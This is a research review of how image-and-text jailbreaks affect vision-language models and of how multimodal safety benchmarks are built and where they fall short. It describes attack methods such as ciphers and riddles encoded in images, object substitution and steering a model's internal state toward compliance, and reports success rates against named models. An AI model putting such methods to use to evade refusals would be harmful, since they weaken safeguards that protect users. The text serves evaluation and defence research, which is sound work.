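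Researchers also disagree about why models answer harmful requests that come with an image. One explanation is that the image prevents the model from recognising the request as harmful. Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognises the harm but still fails to refuse. They note that the evidence for the first explanation came mostly from requests whose harmful part had been moved from the text into the image. This changes the wording of the request, which might itself cause the failure. Some harms, such as fraud or invasion of privacy, are also hard to infer from an image alone.

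To avoid both problems, Wei and colleagues kept the harmful text unchanged and added a picture. They then measured how far the picture moved the model's internal state towards the states in which it gave harmful answers. Let h(I, T) be the state at the last token of the input, just before the model writes its answer, for an image I and a text T. Let μ_jail and μ_ref be the average states for harmful requests that the model answered and refused. The direction from refusal to jailbreak is

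d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

and the shift caused by the image is

s = [h(I, T) − h(no image, T)] · d

The dot product keeps only the part of the change that lies along d, so a picture that changes the model's state in other ways, for example by adding information about colours or faces, can have a shift near zero.

In LLaVA-1.5, successful jailbreaks had larger shifts than refused requests, and harmless inputs had shifts near zero. Both the shift and the attack success rate rose when Wei and colleagues covered harmful pictures with less noise, and both were higher when the picture matched the request more closely. In the same model, even a blank image raised the success rate on HADES requests by 28 percentage points, so the picture's content adds to an effect that a blank image already has.

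This method partly builds in the difference between jailbreaks and refusals, because d comes from comparing those two groups. The model's state just before it answers should also reflect whether it is about to refuse. Wei and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. Pushing LLaVA-1.5's state along d turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of refusals into harmful answers. Removing the shift lowered the success rate on HADES requests with harmful text from 84.9% to 12.4%.

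When only the image carried the harmful meaning, removing the shift helped LLaVA-1.5 less, lowering the rate of harmful answers from 67.0% to 35.3%. There may therefore be a second cause, such as a failure to recognise the harm. On InternVL-Chat-19B, a larger model, the same change lowered the rate from 67.7% to 3.6%, so the shift alone may explain most of that model's harmful answers. Many of the harmful answers included safety warnings, which also suggests that the models detected some risk. The main tests used older open models with at most 19 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

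Azulay and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from images in which a harmless object replaces a dangerous one. In Qwen3-VL-32B, they measured how closely the model's internal state matched a pattern associated with refusal. The match was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful pictures and much weaker for pictures with the harmless substitute. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, they estimated which words the model ranked highest at each layer. Words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the later layers even when the picture showed a harmless one.

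Together, the two results suggest that the model still represents the dangerous idea while its refusal signal is suppressed. But the results come from different models. The word test also used only 20 image pairs and asked the model to describe an object, not to help with anything harmful. Replacing the harmful term in text also weakened the refusal signal, so the suppression may have more to do with indirect requests than with images.

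### The same request in text and in an image

If refusal carried over poorly from text to images, a request should draw more harmful answers as an image than as equivalent text. Azulay and colleagues tested this by encoding 159 HarmBench requests in both forms. They counted a request as successful if at least one of five attempts drew a clear and useful harmful answer.

The cipher gives the closest comparison between image and text, because its text version also replaces each word and supplies a key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of requests in image form and 10.7% in text form. On a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. GPT-5.2 complied with 8.2% in image form and 5.7% in text form, a difference of only four requests. Qwen3-VL-235B complied at almost the same rate in both forms, 86.2% in image and 86.8% in text.

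Riddles gave the opposite result, drawing more harmful answers as text than as images on all five models that Azulay and colleagues tested with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap in favour of images on the cipher, but on riddles its rate of harmful answers was 39.6% with text and 13.8% with images.

The table counts the models on which each form had the higher success rate, and gives the range of differences between them.

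| Encoding | Higher in images | Higher in text | Image rate minus text rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 4 models | 2 models | −0.6 to +30.2 |
| Replaced object | 3 models | 3 models | −6.8 to +26.6 |
| Replaced words | 4 models | 2 models | −26.0 to +29.6 |
| Riddle | 0 models | 5 models | −25.8 to −11.3 |

The image channel therefore differs from text but is not uniformly weaker. Testing only one encoding would have been misleading, because the cipher alone would make images look at least as risky as text on nearly every model, while riddles alone would make them look safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the rates may not describe their current products.

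The text and image versions match less closely for the other encodings. A sentence with one word replaced gives a model different clues from a whole scene with one object replaced, and both kinds of replacement image are compared with the same text version. An image riddle can also be vaguer than a written one. Even for the cipher, the text version had no image, so the comparison includes any effect of merely attaching one.

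Adding a blank image to a request can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the rate for plain harmful requests from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B, an open model, but lowered it in some commercial models. They then encoded 100 HarmBench requests in four ways and sent each version to Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the blank image. The image lowered the success rate for three encodings, two of them by a statistically significant 10 and 12 points, and raised it for the fourth by 10 points, which fell just short of significance. The effect thus seems to depend on both the model and how the request is written. Adding a blank image to the text cipher would have shown how much of Claude Haiku 4.5's 30-point gap came from the cipher being in the image.

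### When the model misunderstands the image

A model that cannot work out what an image means will not give the harmful answer, but this does not show that it would have refused. This problem had already affected the FigStep tests, where CogVLM had the lowest attack success rate of the six models on text questions, at 8.2%. Gong and colleagues read its answers and found that it seldom refused. It handled prompts without an image poorly, often replying that the nonexistent image did not contain the information. Its rate rose to 87.0% with FigStep, probably in large part because the model understood the task better.

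Azulay and colleagues had judges record misunderstandings separately from refusals. A response counted as a misunderstanding if it was incoherent or off topic, such as a mere description of the picture. The table shows the results over all attempts for two of the models. The last column gives the share of responses, excluding misunderstandings, that complied fully. Partial answers make up the rest.

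| Model and encoding | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied fully | Complied, excluding misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, image cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, image riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, text riddle | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 54.6% |
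| Qwen3-VL-235B, image riddle | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56.4% |

A lower compliance rate on image riddles doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, because it may have misunderstood the riddles. Qwen3-VL-235B complied with image riddles half as often as with text riddles, but it also refused them less often and misunderstood most of them. Its two compliance rates are almost the same when misunderstandings are excluded. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with text riddles about four times as often as with image riddles, and about twice as often when misunderstandings are excluded, so poor visual reasoning may explain only part of the difference.

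Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers about 3.5 times as often when the cipher was in an image as when it was in text, and about 5.5 times as often when misunderstandings are excluded. The model refused nearly all the text ciphers and misunderstood almost none, but it refused fewer than half of the image ciphers and misunderstood more than a third. The success rate that includes misunderstandings therefore understates how much weaker the model's refusals were when the cipher was in an image.

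These adjusted rates don't estimate what the model would do if it understood every picture, because the requests it understood may have been simpler, and it may have refused some pictures that looked suspicious without decoding them. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had understood all the image riddles, its rate of full compliance could have been anywhere from 5.4% to 73.2%. The low figure assumes it would have refused every riddle it had misunderstood, and the high figure assumes it would have complied with every one of those. The labels are also uncertain, since the judges disagreed most often about whether a response was a misunderstanding or compliance.

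Misunderstandings were also common in the replacement tests, making up 45% to 64% of the two Qwen models' responses for both text and images. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at visual reasoning. A model could then score worse on the same test without any change in its willingness to refuse.

To check whether a model gives few harmful answers only because it can't decode the requests, a tester could encode harmless requests in the same way and count how many it answers correctly. If it answers most of them correctly, the attack's low success rate is better evidence of safety. If it fails most of them, the test has mainly measured how well the model decodes requests.

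## How datasets of harmful image-and-text cases are built

To build a safety dataset, researchers usually list harm categories, write harmful requests for each category, and find or generate matching images. Some also collect models' responses and label them as safe or harmful. Every step leaves out some harmful cases, either because the researchers exclude them or because their tools cannot produce them.

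The process varies across datasets. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from written requests and illustrates them. *VLJailbreakBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues) also starts from written requests, but uses one model to turn each into image-and-text attacks on another. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BeaverTails-V, which starts from images. This dataset includes responses, so developers can use it to train models as well as test them.

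| | MM-SafetyBench | VLJailbreakBench | BeaverTails-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 13 scenarios | 12 topics, 46 subcategories | 9 primary, 20 secondary |
| Starting point | Requests written by GPT-4 | Requests written by Gemini | Images from a web search |
| Written requests | 1,680 | 916 | About 32,000 |
| Image-and-text cases | 5,040 | 3,654 | About 32,000 |
| Responses included | No | No | Two per case, with preference labels |

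### Choosing the harm categories

Liu, Zhu and colleagues took the 13 scenarios in their taxonomy, or list of harm categories, from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2, leaving out child sexual abuse. These policies also prohibit some requests that aren't malicious. Five of the scenarios concern political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where a model can fail just by voicing a political opinion or advising on something outside its expertise. These five scenarios supply 708 of the 1,680 questions, or 42%.

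The choice of scenarios greatly affects the results. The table gives average attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, weighting each scenario equally. The attack used a reworded question and an image that combined a generated picture with written words.

| Scenarios | Original question, no image | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Eight on crime, hate and similar harms | 11.4% | 55.6% |
| Five on politics and professional advice | 88.4% | 98.6% |
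| All 13 | 41.0% | 72.1% |

The model already answered most of the political and professional questions without an attack, so an attack could hardly raise the rate for those scenarios. Leaving them out increases the measured effect from 31 points to 44. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) introduces a test set, SceneSafetyBench, that keeps only the other eight scenarios.

Taxonomies also cover different harms. BeaverTails-V has categories for animal abuse, environmental damage and dangerous stunts, which have no separate scenarios in MM-SafetyBench, but it has no category for legal advice. Wang and colleagues worked with experts from the humanities and social sciences to extend existing taxonomies. Their dataset paper, *IDEATOR* (2024), cites MM-SafetyBench as the starting point.

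A longer list of topics can still have overlapping categories. VLJailbreakBench lists gender-based violence under both cultural bias and pornography, and it puts online bullying under social attacks but cyberbullying under violent behaviour. The rate for each topic therefore depends partly on which requests the researchers assigned to it.

Merging categories avoids overlaps between them but hides differences within the merged category. In *FALCON*, Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put child abuse and animal abuse into one category, "Abuse", because they thought too many categories would make it harder to train a model to judge harm. A dataset could then contain many cases of one kind and almost none of the other, and its category counts would not show the imbalance.

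### Having language models write the requests

Liu, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write questions that OpenAI's policy barred it from answering. They removed near-duplicates, then had GPT-4 try to answer the rest and discarded any it answered precisely. This last step removes harmless questions, but also harmful ones that GPT-4 failed to recognise. Most of the remaining questions are ones that a well-trained model of 2023 already refused, so the dataset probably lacks the requests such a model was most likely to get wrong.

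The number of questions can also overstate their variety. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that key phrases varied widely in most scenarios, but some keywords kept recurring in the questions about fraud and privacy. The 154 fraud questions may therefore cover relatively few kinds of fraud.

For VLJailbreakBench, Gemini wrote 20 requests for each subcategory, 920 in all. GPT-4o and Llama 3 then checked them and removed four as harmless. Equal numbers make the categories easier to compare, but they don't reflect how often people make such requests or how much damage an answer could do. The final counts also differ from the planned 20, ranging from 12 requests for pornographic text and 13 about suppression by regimes to 22 in several other subcategories. In MM-SafetyBench, the counts range from 44 questions about malware to 167 about financial advice.

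Papers that introduce new datasets often criticise earlier ones. *SafeBench* (2024), a different test set from the one of the same name that Gong and colleagues made for FigStep, criticises existing sets for covering few risks and including requests that are not harmful. Its own 2,300 cases span 23 risk scenarios, but an automatic process generated these too. Using a language model makes it easy to write more requests in a category that the researchers have already thought of, but helps much less in finding categories they have missed.

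### Adding images to finished requests

Many image datasets begin with text because language models can write requests quickly and image generators can then illustrate them. In MM-SafetyBench, GPT-4 picked out a key phrase from each question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used each phrase to make three images related to the question, then reworded the question to refer to an image.

This turned 1,680 questions into 5,040 cases without adding any new harmful requests. Similarly, VLJailbreakBench has 3,654 cases but only 916 requests, each of which appears about four times. More images help test different ways of presenting a request, but the number of cases is a poor guide to how many harms a dataset represents.

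A request may also lose its meaning when a generated picture replaces its key phrase. On the malware questions, generated pictures lowered the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 32.1% to 11.4%, while pictures of the written phrase raised it to 59.1%. The model probably could not tell what the reworded question was about, because malware has no recognisable appearance. Across all 13 scenarios, the average success rate on this model was 44.6% without an image, 45.2% with generated pictures and 72.2% with pictures of the written phrase.

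Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with images. GPT-4 generated search terms for each category, and people refined them. The researchers then collected images through the search engine Yandex, searching harder for images of severe harm, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Finally, they used a vision-language model to write eight prompts for each image.

Starting with images favours harms that can be photographed and found with a search engine. For less visible harms, the picture may contribute little, so most of the harm has to come from the prompt. For example, the dataset's severity guide counts a padlock or network symbol as a minor image of a cybersecurity threat, and an out-of-focus exam paper as a minor image of fraud.

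Ji and colleagues compared how much images matter in different datasets by giving two open models each prompt with and without its image. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were safe, and the table shows the share that were unsafe.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with image | Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | Qwen2-VL-7B, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 21.3% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
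| MM-SafetyBench | 4.1% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| BeaverTails-V | 34.9% | 56.5% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Ji and colleagues argue that images have little influence in the two older datasets. The Qwen2-VL results support this claim, with an increase of 24 points for BeaverTails-V but only 7 for SPA-VL and 12 for MM-SafetyBench. On LLaVA-1.5, however, the three increases were nearly the same, between 19 and 22 points.

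The comparison also lacks a blank or unrelated image, so some of the increase may come from simply adding a picture. The text-only rate for MM-SafetyBench is far below the 41.0% that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured on the same model. Ji and colleagues may have used the reworded questions, which lack the harmful phrase, but the two teams also used different judges.

### When the text already gives the harm away

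If a prompt states the harmful request in full, a model can refuse without using the image. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "visual safety information leakage" for cases where the text reveals the harmful content of the image. In one example, a picture of gambling comes with a question that mentions an online gambling site.

Their definition uses a judge J that classifies an input as safe or unsafe. Let T be the text and I the image. An unsafe pair has leakage if the judge reaches the same verdict without the image:

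J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

Hu and colleagues calculated R₁, the share of image-text pairs in a dataset that the judge labeled unsafe, and R₂, the share that it labeled unsafe both as a pair and as text alone. The difference, R₁ − R₂, is the share that it labeled unsafe only when the image was included.

| Dataset | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (from FigStep) | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40 |
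| JailBreakV-28K, original requests | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, image portion | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91 |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27 |

In each of the four datasets, the judge needed only the text to recognise at least 97% of the pairs it called unsafe. A model could therefore score well by applying what it had learned from text. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that after safety training on text only, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe, but to only 14.0% of the cases in their own dataset.

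The R₁ and R₂ figures depend heavily on the judge, Llama Guard 3 Vision. It classified only 31% of the HarmBench pairs as unsafe, although HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests. If the judge tended to miss harm that only the image conveys, pairs with that kind of harm would be missing from both figures, and the difference between R₁ and R₂ would be too small.

Leakage also depends on which version of the text a tester uses. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) classifies the text in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench as harmless because those attacks move the harmful words into the image. Hu and colleagues show a SafeBench example where the text repeats the words in the image. Both descriptions can be accurate because each dataset has an original question and a version reworded for the attack.

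Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a dataset of 2,241 image-and-text pairs, to avoid leakage. Language models wrote harmful questions about dangerous objects and scenes, or about existing pictures. GPT-4o then rewrote each question to sound harmless and discarded those that still revealed the harm or had lost their original meaning. If a question had no picture, an image generator made one, and another model checked that it matched its description. GPT-4o filtered the finished pairs, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

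Removing the harmful words from a question makes the user's intention harder to determine. One VLSBench question asks about getting fast results with "this equipment", alongside a picture of drugs and syringes. The user might want help with drug use or have a medical reason for asking. The dataset tests whether a model takes the picture into account, but labeling its cases requires more interpretation than labeling openly harmful questions.

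### Harm that appears only in combination

In VLSBench, the image may be harmful in itself, such as a picture of illegal guns. Cases of combined harm meet a stricter requirement, that the image and the text each be harmless alone. For example, *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* pairs a photograph looking down from a rooftop with text about encouraging someone to explore new worlds. Together they may suggest that the user is considering suicide, and a safe response would try to dissuade them.

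Harmful image-and-text cases are hard to produce in large numbers. The SIUO dataset has 167 cases that people designed and 102 that they made with help from GPT-4o. For the second group, the researchers started with 2,000 images and asked GPT-4o to imagine an unsafe event and write a harmless-looking question that could lead to it. GPT-4o often refused, leaving 1,019 questions. An automatic check removed questions that were unsafe as text alone, leaving 964, and human reviewers kept 102 of these, or about one for every twenty original images.

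The reviewers also required unanimous agreement on every case and left out any that might cause political or ethnic disputes. This made the labels consistent. When two independent researchers checked the 167 human-made cases, they disagreed with only 1.8% of the labels. But these criteria also exclude harms on which reasonable people differ, which may be the hardest for a model to respond to well.

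SIUO divides its cases among nine domains and 33 subcategories, or about eight per subcategory on average. It can show that models miss harm that arises from an image and text together, but it has too few cases to estimate how often they miss a particular kind of harm.

*Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) introduces another dataset, MMSafeAware, which applies the same rule to image-and-text pairs that researchers designed by hand. The dataset also includes a separate group of cases that test whether a model is too cautious. Without these cases, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

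*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) presents MSSBench, a dataset of 1,960 image-and-text pairs, half with safe situations and half with unsafe ones. Of the pairs, 1,200 are for a chat assistant and 760 are for an assistant that acts in a physical setting. The score is the share of correct decisions, so a model that treated every situation as dangerous would get only 50%. The even split is good for testing whether a model can tell safe situations from unsafe ones, but unsafe situations are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

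### Keeping the attacks that worked

To build VLJailbreakBench, Wang and colleagues had an attacking model make several image-and-text pairs for each request and try them on a target model. They kept one pair per request for an easier base set and about three for a harder challenge set. They chose successful attacks first and filled any remaining places at random.

The researchers developed the base set against LLaVA-1.5 and the challenge set against GPT-4o mini, and this choice seems to have affected the results. On the base set, the attack success rate was 14.85% for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. On the challenge set, it was 72.2% for GPT-4o mini and 50.2% for the Llama model. *IDEATOR* acknowledges that GPT-4o mini's high rate is "somewhat expected" because the challenge set was developed against it.

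The attacks also worked on models other than GPT-4o mini, including Qwen2-VL, for which the rate was 71.4%. But attacks that failed on GPT-4o mini were unlikely to enter the challenge set, so the set may underrepresent weaknesses that GPT-4o mini does not share.

### Collecting harmful responses

A dataset of requests is enough to test whether a model refuses. To train a judge that recognises harmful answers, researchers also need examples of those answers, and many datasets don't provide them. According to Xue and colleagues, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, HADES and JailBreakV-28K contain no model responses.

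Harmful responses are hard to collect because well-trained models refuse most harmful requests. Researchers can use weaker models, instruct a model to ignore its safety training, or do both. For their Falcon dataset, Xue and colleagues collected responses from three open models, two of them with about 7 billion parameters. They added an instruction designed to provoke harmful answers, because otherwise they might have had too few to train their judge.

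More than 80% of the requests were harmful, but 61.2% of the 57,515 responses were safe, leaving about 22,300 harmful responses. Xue and colleagues removed repetitive, garbled and irrelevant answers, which were common enough to require several rounds of cleaning.

The harmful responses that remain come from a few models given unusual instructions. These responses may contain factual errors or sound different from a more capable model's answers. A judge trained on them could learn to recognise that style and miss an accurate, carefully worded answer that does more harm. Responses to a direct instruction to misbehave may also differ from those produced by an image jailbreak.

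To make the responses in BeaverTails-V more varied, Ji and colleagues collected answers to each prompt from five models. They chose one answer at random and paired it with the one that differed most from it in meaning, as measured by a language model's representations of the answers. This excludes many pairs that differ only slightly.

Ji and colleagues took about 4% of the responses in their dataset from Phi-3.5-vision, because it refused concisely and the other models they used seldom did. The style of the dataset's short refusals therefore comes largely from one model.

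### Labelling the responses

Labels record how well a response meets the researchers' standard of safety. BeaverTails-V labels helpfulness and safety separately, and GPT-4o was apparently the main annotator. The helpfulness score runs from 0 to 3 and ignores any harm the response might do. The safety score runs from −3 for an extremely harmful response to 3 for one that gives detailed reasons against the harm. A plain refusal scores 0 on both scales.

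The labels also record which of the two responses is safer. Annotators cannot declare a tie, so the preferred response can be harmful if the other is worse. In one published example, a plain refusal to help someone manipulate colleagues ranked below a longer answer that discouraged manipulation and suggested honest ways to influence people. Training a model on these preferences therefore teaches it to explain its refusals as well as to refuse.

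People often disagree about which of two answers is less harmful. The text-only predecessor of BeaverTails-V, described in *BeaverTails* (2023), has 333,963 annotations of question-and-answer pairs. Its annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement on the second question. Images can add to the disagreement, since Ji and colleagues found that annotators focused on different parts of a picture.

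To reduce inconsistency, Ji and colleagues also sorted harm into minor, moderate and severe. The paper's guide to judging the severity of images has 20 entries, but four do not match the dataset's 20 secondary categories. The guide has no entries for pornography or sexual crimes, for example, so another team would have to guess how the researchers applied the scale to those categories.

Xue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, label most of Falcon. People labelled only the 1,800 test cases. When the researchers later compared their own judge with GPT-4o on these cases, GPT-4o refused to assess 25 of them, so they dropped those 25 from the comparison. A model can therefore remove cases from a dataset by refusing to label them, as well as by refusing to write them.

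### Material that researchers cannot collect or publish

Some harms are missing from these datasets because collecting examples would be illegal or would itself cause harm. MM-SafetyBench leaves out child sexual abuse altogether, and VLSBench's internal review was meant to exclude images of it. Better methods of finding images would not close this gap. A high safety score on either dataset gives no direct evidence about one of the most serious harms a model could contribute to.

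Other material is legal but hard to obtain. Adult content is rare in Falcon, which Xue and colleagues attribute to filtering by online platforms and the ethical problems of collecting it at scale. Unlicensed professional advice is also rare, because it seldom appears openly in public collections of questions about images and recognising it can take an expert.

Researchers may also restrict access to a finished dataset to reduce the risk of misuse, as Hu and colleagues do by sharing VLSBench only with authorised researchers. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the cases for errors or gaps, but publishing everything would give attackers tested requests and let developers train models on the test cases.

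### Reusing older datasets

New datasets often take their requests, images or categories from older ones. Falcon's requests and images come from SPA-VL, JailBreakV-28K and HADES, while its responses and labels are new. Each source can fill gaps in the others, but Falcon will still lack any request or image that is missing from all three.

A dataset that reuses cases from earlier datasets can also inherit their weaknesses. Hu and colleagues found that the text of JailBreakV-28K's original requests almost always reveals the harm, so any of these requests in Falcon probably do the same. Ji and colleagues found that more than half of the images in some SPA-VL categories were harmless, and Xue and colleagues report that only about 20% of the images in Falcon are harmful. Falcon's size is therefore a poor measure of how well it represents harm that depends on the image.

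A new dataset can also have the same proportions as the older one it draws on. *SGM* (2025) describes a collection of harmful responses that its researchers generated for images from MM-SafetyBench. Only 62 of the 2,360 cases in this part of the collection (2.6%) concern malware, the same share as in MM-SafetyBench (44 of 1,680 questions).

Recent work still reuses earlier material. SceneSafetyBench, from October 2026, combines questions from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep with others written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and pairs them with new images from the web. Its eight categories come from a taxonomy based on company policies from 2023.

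The categories in BeaverTails-V draw partly on two text datasets, BeaverTails and an earlier Anthropic collection of conversations. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) explains that researchers used the Anthropic collection to build BeaverTails. Those text datasets had no natural place for harms that depend on seeing something, such as identifying a person in a photograph, so researchers who adapt their categories have to add such harms.

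Researchers also use the same datasets for training and testing. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on about 30,000 BeaverTails-V examples and tested on roughly 590 others from the same dataset, with 28 to 30 for most categories. The test examples are new to the model, but they come from the same searches, prompt-writing model and taxonomy as the training examples. The researchers also tested the model on MM-SafetyBench, which uses different images and scenarios, so it is a more independent test.

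## How to measure what a dataset leaves out

A dataset's coverage is the share of the harmful cases that matter that it represents. Researchers often support a claim of broad coverage by counting harm categories, but coverage can mean four different things:

- Categories: which kinds of harm the taxonomy names.
- Cases: how varied the requests are within each category.
- Combinations: whether each category appears with different kinds of image, languages and contexts.
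- Responses: which forms of harmful answer the dataset includes, if it includes answers at all.

A complete list of categories can hide large gaps in the other three.

### Categories and the cases inside them

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) compared their test set with four earlier image datasets. They checked each for two severe hazards: weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and child sexual exploitation.

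| Dataset | Cases | Categories | Weapons of mass destruction | Child sexual exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTS | 400 | 5 | No | No |
| FigStep | 500 | 10 | No | No |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 | 13 | No | No |
| JailBreakV-28K | 28,000 | 16 | No | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | 1,900 | 14 | Yes | Yes |

JailBreakV-28K has the most cases and the longest list of categories, but it has no category for either of the two severe hazards. Kumar and colleagues count 14 categories in the new dataset. They say they counted only broad categories, but they counted each severe hazard as four. Counting each once would give eight categories.

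The new dataset includes both hazards but also has gaps. Its 1,900 prompts appear to be 190 requests, each in ten forms: one text, three image and six audio. Only 30 of the requests concern child sexual exploitation, which is seven or eight for each of its four subtypes. Every image shows only written words, because Kumar and colleagues removed other kinds of image that had limited effect on the models they tested. The dataset therefore can't be used to test whether a model recognises a harmful photograph.

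Counting cases can also overstate how much of a subject a dataset covers. *LJ-Bench* (2026), which introduces a text dataset organised around US crime, examined the 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench. Most were near-duplicates, often differing by only one or two words. LJ-Bench has 15 requests about bombs, but they cover different aspects of the subject.

Some categories have hardly any cases. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sorted HarmBench requests by another dataset's taxonomy and found 103 under "harm and misuse", 14 under physical harm, 11 under mental harm and one under privacy and property. Many subcategories had between one and five requests. One request is enough to put a category on the list but is very weak evidence about how a model handles the rest of it.

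### Counting the combinations

VLJailbreakBench has 3,654 cases in 46 subcategories, according to *IDEATOR*. Suppose a tester wanted to cover each subcategory with five types of image (photographs, drawings, diagrams, screenshots and pictures of written words) and in ten languages. The number of combinations, or cells, would be

46 × 5 × 10 = 2,300

Spread evenly, 3,654 cases would give about 1.6 per cell. If they fell into cells at random, many cells would get none. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number of empty cells for K equally likely cells and n cases:

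K × (1 − 1/K)ⁿ ≈ K × e^(−n/K)

With K = 2,300 and n = 3,654, about 470 cells, or one in five, would be empty. To measure the success rate in every cell to within about ten percentage points, the tester would need around 100 cases per cell, or 230,000 in total. Distinguishing four contexts, such as a user who seems to be a child or one who seems to be a professional, would quadruple that number.

A tester could cover every pair of features, instead of every combination of three, with only 460 cases. These would include each subcategory in each language, each subcategory with each image type, and each language with each image type. But they would not reveal a failure that occurs only when a particular subcategory, image type and language appear together, and there would be too few of them to estimate separate rates.

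Leaving out some combinations, such as photographs of malware, hardly creates a gap. But a tester can't assume that the effects of image and language are independent. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten languages with two kinds of harmful case. When the image carried most of the harm, attacks succeeded more often on average in high-resource languages, those with plenty of training data, but when the text did, they succeeded more often in the other languages. Testing images only in English, and other languages only in text, would have missed this reversal.

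Their dataset has far more pairs per cell than VLJailbreakBench would have if it were divided into the hypothetical 2,300. It contains 100,440 image-and-text pairs in eight categories and ten languages. In about half the pairs, the harm is in the image, which can be a picture, written words or both. In the rest, it is in the text. Combining these four cases with the categories and languages gives 320 cells, with an average of 314 pairs each. The smallest cells, for malware, should have about 136 pairs each if the languages are equally represented.

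But much of this size comes from repetition. Shi and colleagues built an English set and translated it, and the three kinds of image seem to present the same ideas in different forms. Counting each idea once, in one language, leaves about 6,700 cases. MM-SafetyBench supplied 43% of the pairs in which the image carries the harm, so some of that benchmark's gaps probably remain.

Shi and colleagues also compared their dataset with earlier ones. Of the five earlier datasets that used images, only MLLMGuard included a language in a non-Latin script. This comparison and the one by Kumar and colleagues both identify real gaps, but neither is an independent audit. Each comes from a paper that introduces a rival dataset, and that dataset does well on every feature compared.

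### Gaps that translation does not fill

A translated dataset covers only the harms that its original writers thought of. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) searched the 80,587 prompts in 12 open English safety datasets for 20 terms for harms rooted in Bengali culture. The only match was "dowry", in a prompt unrelated to Bangladesh. A word search can miss prompts that describe these harms in other words, so the gap may be smaller than this result suggests. Still, translating these datasets into Bengali would probably produce few requests about dowry violence.

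In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets containing Hausa, Swahili or French, most of them text-only. For each language in a dataset, they checked the dataset paper's account of how researchers had produced the material and, where possible, the published files. The table shows whether people originally wrote any of the material in that language.

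| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | No material at all | Culturally adapted translations only | Yes |
| Extremism | No material at all | Partly | Translations only |
| Sexual content | Translations only | Culturally adapted translations only | Yes |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Yes | Translations only |

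The audit found no original material on self-harm or sexual content in either African language. Onuoha and colleagues consider this the most urgent gap, because people often refer to both subjects indirectly, through idioms that a translation from English will not contain. Languages with more available data did not always have fewer gaps. Swahili had original material on misinformation because researchers had studied a particular election, while French had none.

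Published sizes were often misleading. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 items merged three older collections, so adding its size to theirs would count the same posts twice. Another dataset had 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper, but only 300 in the public release. One person rated how severe the gaps were in each language of each dataset, so those ratings are less certain than these counts.

Writing original material is slow, and a single author can include only what they know. *LSR* (2026) presents 14 test prompts for each of four West African languages, spread over four harm categories. It acknowledges that the prompts reflect one researcher's cultural knowledge and recommends at least 50 per language for serious use.

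### Kinds of harmful response

Datasets that include answers can also leave out some kinds of answer. Kumar and colleagues had a judge sort 760 responses from Llama 4 Scout, an open model, into 12 kinds. The judge rated 305 responses as harmful: 155 gave instructions along with a warning, 136 complied openly, 13 complied while moralising, and one transformed material in a way that the judge usually considered acceptable. A dataset whose harmful examples all complied openly would leave out the kinds that made up more than half of the harmful answers in this test.

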